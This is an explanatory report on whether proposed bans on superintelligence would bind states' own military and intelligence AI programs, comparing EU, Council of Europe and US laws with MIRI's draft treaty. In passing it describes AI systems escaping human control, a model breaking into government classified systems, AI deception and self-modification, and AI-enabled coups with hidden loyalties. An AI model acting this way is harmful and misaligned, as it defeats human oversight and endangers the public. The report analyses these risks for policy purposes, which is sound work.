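# Can a Ban on Superintelligence Bind the Militaries and Intelligence Agencies of the States That Sign It?

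## What a ban on superintelligence would forbid

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from science and engineering to strategy and persuasion. It remains hypothetical, but several of the largest AI companies openly aim to build it. Since 2025 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed banning it by national law, treaty or both. A ban here means a binding rule against developing superintelligence or taking the steps that lead to it.

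Lawmakers need a tighter definition than that. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States in September 2026, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would therefore cover an AI that is only as good as people at many things. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence. It sets a stricter test, under which an AI is superintelligent if it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely run that test on a finished system, so most of the draft's rules cover the training, chips and research that come earlier.

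### The case for a ban and the case against

Most of the proposals are driven by fear of losing control. Engineers grow a modern AI from enormous quantities of data instead of writing it line by line, and they understand little of the result. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that they understand about three percent. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that a system far more capable than its makers could pursue its own aims and that nobody could stop it. Even if somebody solved the control problem, the company or government that held an obedient superintelligence could overpower every rival and ignore its own voters, and no one could take the system away. War is another danger, and it could come before any superintelligence exists. The Machine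 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, warns in its *Summary* of a draft agreement from November 2025 that states which grasp the threat may attack others that are trying to build such a system.

Opponents object that a ban would cap the same kind of training that produces AI well short of superintelligence, which already brings scientific and commercial gains. They also cite rivalry between countries. On the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a website where "Super Intelligence" means AI in general, the administration describes a race whose winner will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards. If that is right, a country that stops gives the lead to one that does not. Other opponents doubt that the danger is real. Even Sanders granted that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, in a Senate speech reported in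 Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how likely disaster is, which nobody can measure, and the rest on whether other countries would stop too.

### How a ban would work

A treaty's parties are the states that join it and are bound by it. MIRI's agreement starts with two, the United States and China, and lets others join later. The treaty draft that accompanies the book is open to all states from the start. Both drafts cap training, limit research, control chips and place a general duty on each party.

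The cap applies to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over and over, so the total FLOP roughly measures the size of the effort, and bigger efforts have tended to produce more capable models. The two drafts set the same thresholds.

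| Size of the training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors may monitor and halt the run | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than two years |

Post-training, the later rounds that refine a model after its first large run, has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. The treaty draft counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so a party could not build up an old model without limit.

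These numbers are low. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. The cap would therefore forbid anyone to repeat training runs that companies finished years ago, which produced models far short of superintelligence. The drafters accept this because nobody knows which further step would be the dangerous one. The draft treaty also includes a legal presumption that unauthorized training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then not have to prove a laboratory's intent, which would be hopeless if the laboratory kept secrets.

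The third column of the table shows how the cap fits with the rules on hardware. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and the treaty draft rates it at 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about 63 million seconds, or two years, to perform 10²⁴. Real training runs are slower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, is also the largest that either draft lets anyone keep outside monitored sites. Ten thousand H100s would pass the cap in 28 hours. A single undeclared data center could defeat the treaty in a few days, which is why the drafters care so much about where the chips are.

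Chips are also easier to follow than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines for making the most advanced ones. The drafts would have inspectors track output at these few companies. The treaty draft would also give each party 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it into sites open to inspection. Checking that other parties comply, through means such as inspections, declarations and satellites, is called verification. Miotti is optimistic about it because large data centers use as much power as small cities, and he points out that the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite pictures. But he expects the advantage to fade within years, as algorithms improve and chips shrink.

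MIRI's agreement would limit research because a fixed cap on compute becomes less effective as researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. It would restrict work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many distant sites, and on methods that sharply cut the compute a powerful general system needs. It would not restrict narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. The research limits are the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a better algorithm fits in a few pages of notes, while heat and power use can reveal a hall full of chips.

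These rules rest on the first article of the treaty draft, in which each party promises not to develop superintelligence itself and to prevent anyone else from doing so within its borders and jurisdiction. Only the first promise covers the government's own work. A national law such as the Sanders–Casar bill carries out the second, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms.

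### Who is calling for one

The best-known appeal for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, for which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, gathered signatures. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Besides AI scientists, the signers Miotti lists include Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Rice and Mullen once held senior posts in the institutions a ban would have to bind, but both had left office when they signed, and officials still in post have said much less.

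ControlAI campaigns for a treaty banning superintelligence. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit it at home first, then form an agreement with other countries. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build superintelligence. By his count, more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of extinction from AI and asked for binding limits, up to a ban.

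He repeated the appeal in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published during the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, when AI dominated the speeches. Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, describes the week's events in his response, *Statement* (2026). On Monday, a group of governments led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the Security Council. Amodei warned that day that badly managed AI could endanger humanity (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

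Very little of this amounted to a call for a ban. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the governments' declaration asks for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raises the possibility of an international oversight body. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. Civil-society groups went further that week. *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect, 2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Because this is only one way to reach superintelligence, limiting it would not be a general ban.

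Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on the same Wednesday. It would add a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it had poor chances in a Republican Congress. Its chances have since improved slightly, as Sanders will try again in January 2027 with a Senate majority behind him, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. But the president opposes him and will still hold the veto, and the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The vice president made that preference plain in Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’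 executive order and industry accord*, which covered the launch of a voluntary pact with the industry.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

The order in that headline has made the subject harder to read about. On September 29, 2026, Trump told every executive department and agency to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, meaning machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That includes spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super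 intelligence’*).

The White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence", where "super intelligence" means AI of every kind. A reader used to the older meaning would take this for an official plan to build what the campaigners want to forbid. Usage is uneven even inside the government. Giella found both terms on the State Department's page for a single program. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old name, AI, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve SI for models at or near true superintelligence. Spelling helps a little, since the industry usually writes superintelligence as one word. The confusion could do real damage in a negotiation, because an American official who refuses to give up "Super Intelligence" may only mean AI in general.

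### The enforcer's own laboratories

These drafts all depend on governments to sign the treaty, pass the law, open data centers to inspectors and prosecute firms that exceed the cap. But governments also own the programs that are hardest to detect. A state program is AI development that a government's armed forces or intelligence agencies run or pay for, usually under classification. A company's cluster leaves traces in chip sales, power contracts and job advertisements, and a court can order the company to hand over its records. But a government can classify a program's budget and building, and decide which of its own judges and legislators may know about them.

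A state's agencies also have reasons to want superintelligence. Miotti recounts that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Miotti tells the story as a warning, but an intelligence service that breaks into other countries' systems could see it as a reason to acquire such a model.

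A ban can therefore bind states only if governments accept a rule that covers their own militaries and intelligence agencies, even though they could hold out for a text that exempts both. They would then have to obey it in places that outsiders can hardly inspect. One government might refuse to sign anything that covered its armed forces but comply with whatever it did sign, while another might sign the whole text and hide a laboratory that violates it.

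## Which AI rules and draft bans cover armed forces and spy agencies

Both major AI laws that European governments have agreed since 2024 contain a national-security exemption, a clause that puts military, defense or intelligence activity outside the law. Other texts have no such exemption because they put duties only on companies, or because they cover how commanders use AI and not what anyone may build. The drafts that would clearly stop a state from developing superintelligence in its own laboratories do not yet have legal force.

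### What the European laws leave out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 forbids a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and puts duties on the makers of high-risk systems and large general-purpose models. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. In a recital, the legislators explained that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state alone, and that they considered international law a better framework for AI in war.

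Article 2(3) exempts AI based on its purpose. Lawmakers could instead have based the exemption on who develops it, exempting the defense ministry and binding everyone else. Under the purpose test, a model that a private company trains only to plan missile defense for an army is exempt, while a model that an army laboratory trains to schedule surgeries in a civilian hospital is covered. A test based on the developer would reverse both results.

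The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and an army, it must comply with the Act as the seller, although the army's own use stays exempt. If the police borrow a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to it from then on, even if the software is unchanged.

EU judges had earlier given more weight to who was acting. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British law that made telecom operators hand bulk data to the intelligence agencies. Britain argued that EU law did not apply because the matter concerned national security. The court disagreed because the law imposed duties on private operators, and it suggested that the answer would differ if a state collected the data itself. The AI Act's exemption, by contrast, applies regardless of the type of entity, so a contractor that builds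 a system solely for an intelligence service can claim the same exemption as the service.

A superintelligence could probably meet the "exclusively" condition despite its generality, because the test is the purpose for which somebody supplies or uses a system, not the range of its abilities. An intelligence service could train a system able to do almost anything, use it only for intelligence work and qualify for the exemption. It might not even need the exemption. The Act's duties on general-purpose models, which are heavier above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, begin when a provider places the model on the EU market, so they would not apply to a model that never leaves a classified building.

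The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it that month. Unlike most AI rules, this convention applies first of all to the state. Parties must apply it to their public authorities and to private firms acting for them, and they have more latitude over the rest of the private sector. But Article 3 contains three exclusions:

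- Matters of national defense fall outside the convention altogether.
- A party need not apply it to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the country's democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is outside too, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

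The security exclusion is looser than the EU's, since it covers any activity "related to" national security. The research exclusion would be a bigger problem in a ban on superintelligence, because such a ban is meant to stop a system before anyone finishes it. A ban with the same research exclusion would exempt most of the work it was written to prevent, in both civilian and military laboratories.

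The two European texts show what governments have asked for when negotiating AI rules with one another, though neither was meant as a ban on superintelligence. The UN General Assembly similarly limited its first resolution devoted to AI, adopted in March 2024, to the non-military domain.

### Promises that leave the state free to build

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, places duties only on companies, so it needs no exemption for armed forces or spy agencies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to a four-point plan. They are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended), give oversight staff enough power to stop a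 model from breaking into technical systems, accept outside assessments, and have an independent board-level committee review reports on their controls.

The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the president also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could in principle look at federal programs, but the commitments themselves cover only what companies do. Intelligence agencies came up at the launch only as enforcers, when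 reporters asked about misuse and Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch bad actors.

Some other texts do apply to armed forces, but they limit the use of AI systems rather than their development, so a government may still build and own a system but not use it in certain ways. Almost everything states have agreed about military AI so far is a limit on use.

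The best-known example comes from the intergovernmental summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*, a political declaration with no legal force. It calls for military AI to comply with international law, for people to remain responsible for what it does, and for humans to stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It does not forbid any system for being too capable. China, the largest military power apart from the United States, did not endorse it, though it had supported a milder call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China's decision to stay out of a declaration that would have restricted it very little is a poor sign for a far more restrictive ban on superintelligence.

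China and the United States have had more success with each other. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Neither agreement limits the AI systems that the two governments can train. Two months earlier, when Xi visited Washington, Sanders had urged Trump to work with him on limits that included a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna had asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards" (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026).

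Congress has started to consider binding the American military by statute, and these rules too would mostly govern use. In June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) covered a draft defense bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill would in effect forbid the military to let AI launch nuclear weapons or use lethal force unless the process includes "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also forbid the armed forces to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Systems would have to be designed, as well as deployed, so that commanders exercised "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force. That requirement applies to development, but it governs the design of the controls and does not limit how capable the system may be. The ban on lethal force is also weaker than it sounds, because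 the phrase about human judgment has been in a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and that directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the same month. Its official title describes its subject as the "secure and accountable use" of AI by the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War.

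Limits on use are worth having for the AI that armies own today, but they assume that commanders will control the system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full version of MIRI's proposal, reject that assumption for superintelligence. They allow that AI used as a tool could cause terrible wars or entrench a dictatorship, but they think humanity would probably survive. They see a greater danger in systems that do not remain passive tools. If they are right, a general's promise to keep a person in the loop would not prevent a military laboratory from losing control of a system before any commander had used it.

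### How MIRI's draft would bind the state

MIRI's draft limits development, and its first duty falls on governments. Under Article I, a party commits that it "does not develop" superintelligence. The article does not need to list the government bodies it covers, because international law treats the conduct of any organ of a state as the conduct of the state, even when the organ disobeys its orders. The UN's International Law Commission set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A party's army, signals-intelligence service and weapons laboratories are all its organs. A private contractor's work also counts if the contractor acts on the state's instructions. A party could not plead that its secrecy laws prevented it from complying, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty.

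Article IV applies the limits on training compute to everyone, and the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would immediately restrict defense ministries. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both companies released these models in 2025 for anyone to download. The army of a state that joined the agreement could not train its own equivalent of either.

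The agreement is supposed to preserve access to existing AI, so its compute limits would not stop an army from running an existing model to pick targets or sift intercepted messages. A state that also wanted to limit military use would have to sign something like the REAIM blueprint. Inspectors would check whether the army's data centers, including classified ones, were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, a risk that would be especially serious at classified sites.

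An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It can admit others, and the proposal anticipates that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development may join. A technical body below it coordinates the restrictions and inspections. The Council holds a veto. While it has only two members, neither can be outvoted, so no change to the rules could pass if Washington or Beijing objected. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they want the agreement to reflect where power over AI lies, and they argue that it can respond faster if few governments have to consent to a change.

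The same arrangement gives the two governments with most to gain from an exception a large say in granting one. Article IV allows carve-outs, such as for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if the technical body authorizes them. Requiring this authorization is stricter than the European approach, in which each state judges for itself what its security requires. None of the listed examples is military, but they are only examples, and the Council sits above the technical body. If both members wanted to train a defensive cyber model above the cap, each could accept the other's request in return for its own. The thresholds can also be changed, during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect, so the two governments could agree to raise them, and smaller parties would have no veto.

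Rivalry gives some protection against such a bargain, because neither government would want to let the other train a stronger model. It gives less protection if both come to fear a third state or a terrorist group more than they fear each other.

Intelligence agencies belong to the states that the proposal would bind, and they would also do much of the checking. To find existing chips, agencies and police forces would combine supply-chain records with mandatory reports, power consumption data, challenge inspections (which one party can demand of another at a suspected site) and tips from whistleblowers. The agreement would support independent efforts by the United States and China to verify each other's compliance, in addition to the common inspections. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects, and they call providing it a key aim.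 An agency may therefore have to search for the kind of foreign laboratory that its own government has asked it to run. The draft's articles on whistleblower protection, force against violators and withdrawal all affect how far a government could get away with such a project.

The limits on research would bind state scientists in the same way, and compliance would be checked partly through interviews. A cryptographer at the National Security Agency seems unlikely to sit for such an interview with Chinese inspectors present. The proposal's appendices include a staged path to the full agreement, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for that agreement does not exist today.

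### The bills before the US Congress

A treaty covers a state's armed forces even if it never mentions them, but an American statute that doesn't mention them is presumed not to. This makes it unclear whether the Sanders–Casar bill would cover them. Under the summary published by Sanders and Casar, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The summary does not mention the Department of War, the intelligence agencies or classified programs.

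Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute excludes the government unless Congress has shown otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), holding that a federal agency was not a "person" entitled to use a new procedure for challenging patents. "Entity" is broader, and a judge might well read it to include an agency. Defining "entity" to include every department of the United States would remove the doubt.

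The sponsors have focused on companies. The announcement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", and all the cases it cites of AI escaping control come from private laboratories. The bill's requirements are also aimed at companies. Roll Call reported that firms would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and obtain its final approval before release. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would also need a charter from the department, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, but the CIA is not a chartered company.

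The penalties also fit companies better than government agencies. The "corporate death penalty" could shut down a contractor that built a forbidden system for the Pentagon, which would constrain the armed forces because they buy much of their AI from companies. It would have no effect on an agency that Congress created. Officials are persons, so prosecutors could in theory seek the 20-year sentence against one. But the prosecutors work for the same president as the official, and the defendant would certainly argue that the government had authorized the work.

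Sanders and Casar compare those sentences with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act forbids any person to develop an atomic weapon, and it defines "person" to include government agencies, except the one it puts in charge of making the bombs. Congress can therefore bind its own departments when it wants to, but it can also forbid a weapon to everyone else while the state builds thousands.

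Two smaller provisions would matter if the bill did apply to the government. Roll Call reported that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Nuclear weapons laboratories have an obvious use for the first ability, and intelligence services for the second. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". An attack ordered by US Cyber Command is authorized, so under that wording a military hacking model could keep its abilities.

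The bill's pause on advanced AI is temporary and looser than MIRI's cap. Stan reports that it covers systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's limit. Ten thousand H100 chips at full speed would reach that figure in just under twelve days. The pause would not apply to a federal agency's systems below that threshold, even if the word "entity" covered the agency.

A treaty might also bring the agencies under a ban. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements against superintelligence. If those talks produced a treaty with a clause like MIRI's Article I, the United States as a state, including its agencies, would owe that duty to other countries, even if the domestic law still covered only companies. A U.S. court might be unable to enforce the treaty against the Pentagon, but another country in the treaty could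 treat a Pentagon project as a violation.

Three other proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026, none of them a general ban on superintelligence. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their effect on government programs depends largely on what triggers each duty.

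Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An intelligence agency that trained a model for its own analysts would not release it, so the rule would not apply unless the law counted internal use as a release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models act against third parties in unintended ways, and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators with clearances would probably see some of a company's defense work, but they would not be posted at the National Security Agency. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an agency would have little to be exempt from beyond the evaluations and the power to block a model.

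All three have the same practical difficulty with state programs. A Commerce Department office would have to learn that a classified model existed before it could block the model, and the president supervises both that office and the agency keeping that secret.

### The texts compared

| Text | Legal force | Are state programs covered? | Development or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law | No, if the purpose is exclusively military, defense or national security | Both, mainly once a system reaches the market or enters service |
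| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding on states that ratify it | Defense is outside; each party may leave out national security | Mainly use; most research is outside |
| REAIM blueprint (2024) | Political declaration; China did not endorse it | Yes, for the armed forces of states that endorse it | Mainly use; no cap on capability |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary; six companies | No | Companies' controls on their own models |
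| Trump–Xi understanding (November 2026) | Political understanding | Yes, for military decisions | Use |
| Senate draft defense bill (June 2026) | Draft | Yes, the US military | Mainly use, with a rule on design |
| S. 4656 (June 2026) | Bill | Yes, the Department of War | Use, by its official title |
| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | Bill | Unclear; the sponsors' summary does not mention them | Both |
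| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Doubtful; approval depends on release | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Contractors probably; the main duties fall on companies | Both |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Doubtful; it sets no binding safety standards | Evaluations and a power to block models |
| MIRI draft agreement (November 2025) | Proposal by a nonprofit; would bind parties | Yes, as acts of the state | Development |

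## Whether exempting state programs defeats a ban

Most campaigners for a ban want it to bind governments as well as companies. They give four reasons: nobody could control a superintelligence, rivals would keep building while an exempt program existed, companies could use defense contracts to avoid the ban, and an exempt government would become too powerful. These reasons depend on different facts, so a person can reject one without rejecting the others, and a narrow exemption may address only some of them.

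### Nobody could control it

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote, when they announced their draft agreement, that dangerous AI development "by anyone anywhere threatens everyone everywhere." They assume that developers do not know how to control a system far more capable than themselves, that a defense ministry using the same training methods would not know how either, and that the damage would cross borders. If all three assumptions are true, the training is equally dangerous whether a company or an army runs it.

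Miotti concludes that no country has an interest in any actor, "including itself," building superintelligence. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, adds that an uncontrollable system would strip every state of its sovereignty. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. He says that if humanity loses control to AI, neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party will keep control of its country. He acknowledges that the formal results supporting his view do not prove it. Scher and colleagues' argument does not require certainty, because they regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable.

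A supporter of an exemption can accept the danger and still argue that fewer builders would reduce it. Companies do most of the dangerous work today. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which governments own and operate. Scher and colleagues also think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet. If five projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With a single exempt project it would be 10 percent, so the ban would have removed about three-quarters of the risk. A government without commercial competitors could also go slowly, and Scher and colleagues grant that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

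The result depends on the assumptions. If each project has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting five projects to one only lowers the overall risk from near certainty to 90 percent. The risks are probably not independent either, because if the projects share an unsound training method, the exempt one will fail for the same reason as the others. There would also be more than one exempt project, since every state that signed could claim the exemption. Having fewer projects helps most if the danger comes from haste and carelessness, and even then it leaves a risk that MIRI would not accept.

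Governments might also guard a dangerous system better than companies do. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for ControlAI, oppose anyone building superintelligence, but they give good evidence for this point. They complain that AI companies publish key techniques, let the public use their best models, don't require security clearances, and don't follow the American rules that protect arms technology. They point out that nobody would let Lockheed Martin publish the critical details of the F-35. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a national project with strong security, partly because of espionage.

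This reply is persuasive about theft, since guards and clearances would make it harder for a terrorist or a foreign spy to get a dangerous model. But they would do little to restrain a model that acted on its own, and General Rudd's account of the Mythos break-ins casts doubt on the security of the government's own networks. Secrecy would also keep outside scientists from spotting a problem. A classified program could hardly win the scientific consensus and public support that the Statement on Superintelligence demands. In a debate Shapira hosted, *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, the physicist Max Tegmark said that rejecting the statement means letting people build superintelligence without such a consensus. An exemption would let a government do this.

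### Rivals would keep building

This reason holds whether or not anybody can control superintelligence. Rival governments need only believe that an exempt program could give its owner a lasting advantage, and prefer racing to falling behind. Aguirre describes them reasoning that an uncontrolled system would threaten everyone, while a controlled one would threaten every adversary of the country that owns it. ControlAI wants mutual inspection partly for this reason. Leahy and Alfour argue that adversaries who can check that the United States is not building superintelligence will have less cause to escalate.

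An exemption could alarm a rival more than today's open race does. Foreign governments now learn much about American AI from product releases, research papers and job advertisements. If only the armed forces could do the most advanced work, it would move to the places where outsiders see least. MIRI's agreement lets parties use sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow attacks against facilities that develop superintelligence. A rival would have no such right against an exempt laboratory, because the laboratory's work would be legal, but it would fear that work just as much.

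The strongest reply is that the states that matter would not sign a ban without an exemption. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt, and they expect militarily strong countries to join only if the agreement serves their security. A state that stayed out would have no obligations under the treaty, while one that signed with an exemption would at least stop its companies from building superintelligence and accept some inspectors, and it might agree to stricter terms later. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, and almost every other country joined it.

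Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that treaty members would monitor and pressure countries that refuse to sign, and might have to use military force. That could work against a small state, but it is not a serious plan for making the United States or China sign, and no treaty can work without both of them.

An exemption would have to cover both the United States and China, since neither would let the other build alone. The result would be two classified programs, with each government afraid of the other's. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so neither program could slow down much. The nuclear bargain was between states that had the bomb and states that mostly did not, whereas Washington and Beijing are much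 closer to equals in AI. Exempting both would let the most dangerous part of their race continue, though the ban would still be a useful limit on companies.

Leahy and Alfour suggest a different way to win signatures. They distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, such as chips and the models already in circulation, which armies use in war. They propose that each country ban superintelligence immediately, because an uncontrollable system able to stage a coup would threaten that country's own government as well as the rest of the world. They would limit precursors only through agreements that take effect once enough states have joined. An army would then keep the tools it has and might see less need for an exemption, though how much less depends on the cap. Under MIRI's limit, an army could not train its own equivalent of models that companies gave away in 2025, which its generals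 might reasonably see as losing a real weapon.

### Companies could shelter behind defense contracts

Because private firms build most advanced AI, a state program would probably hire them. A company barred from training a model above the cap for its customers could then train one for an army. Even if the army kept the model, the firm's engineers would retain what they learned by building it.

Knowledge of more efficient training methods from an exempt program would weaken the cap for everyone else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The research limits in MIRI's draft are meant to stop such progress, but an exempt contractor could continue it. The draft would restrict civilian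 developers to approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP, but it would not check smaller runs.

Careful drafting could close most of this loophole. A treaty could exempt only government employees working at named government sites and forbid them to take the methods elsewhere. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and think that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. A ban on commercial work would leave many of them looking for jobs, so the government could easily hire the staff it needed. This exemption would keep companies out, but it would gather the scarcest experts in a state laboratory, which makes the worry about government power worse.

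### An exempt government would become too powerful

This argument assumes that the system does obey its owners. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that replaced these people could be loyal to one leader. Someone could also build a secret, hard-to-detect loyalty into AI systems, or senior officials could have sole access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The report lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters.

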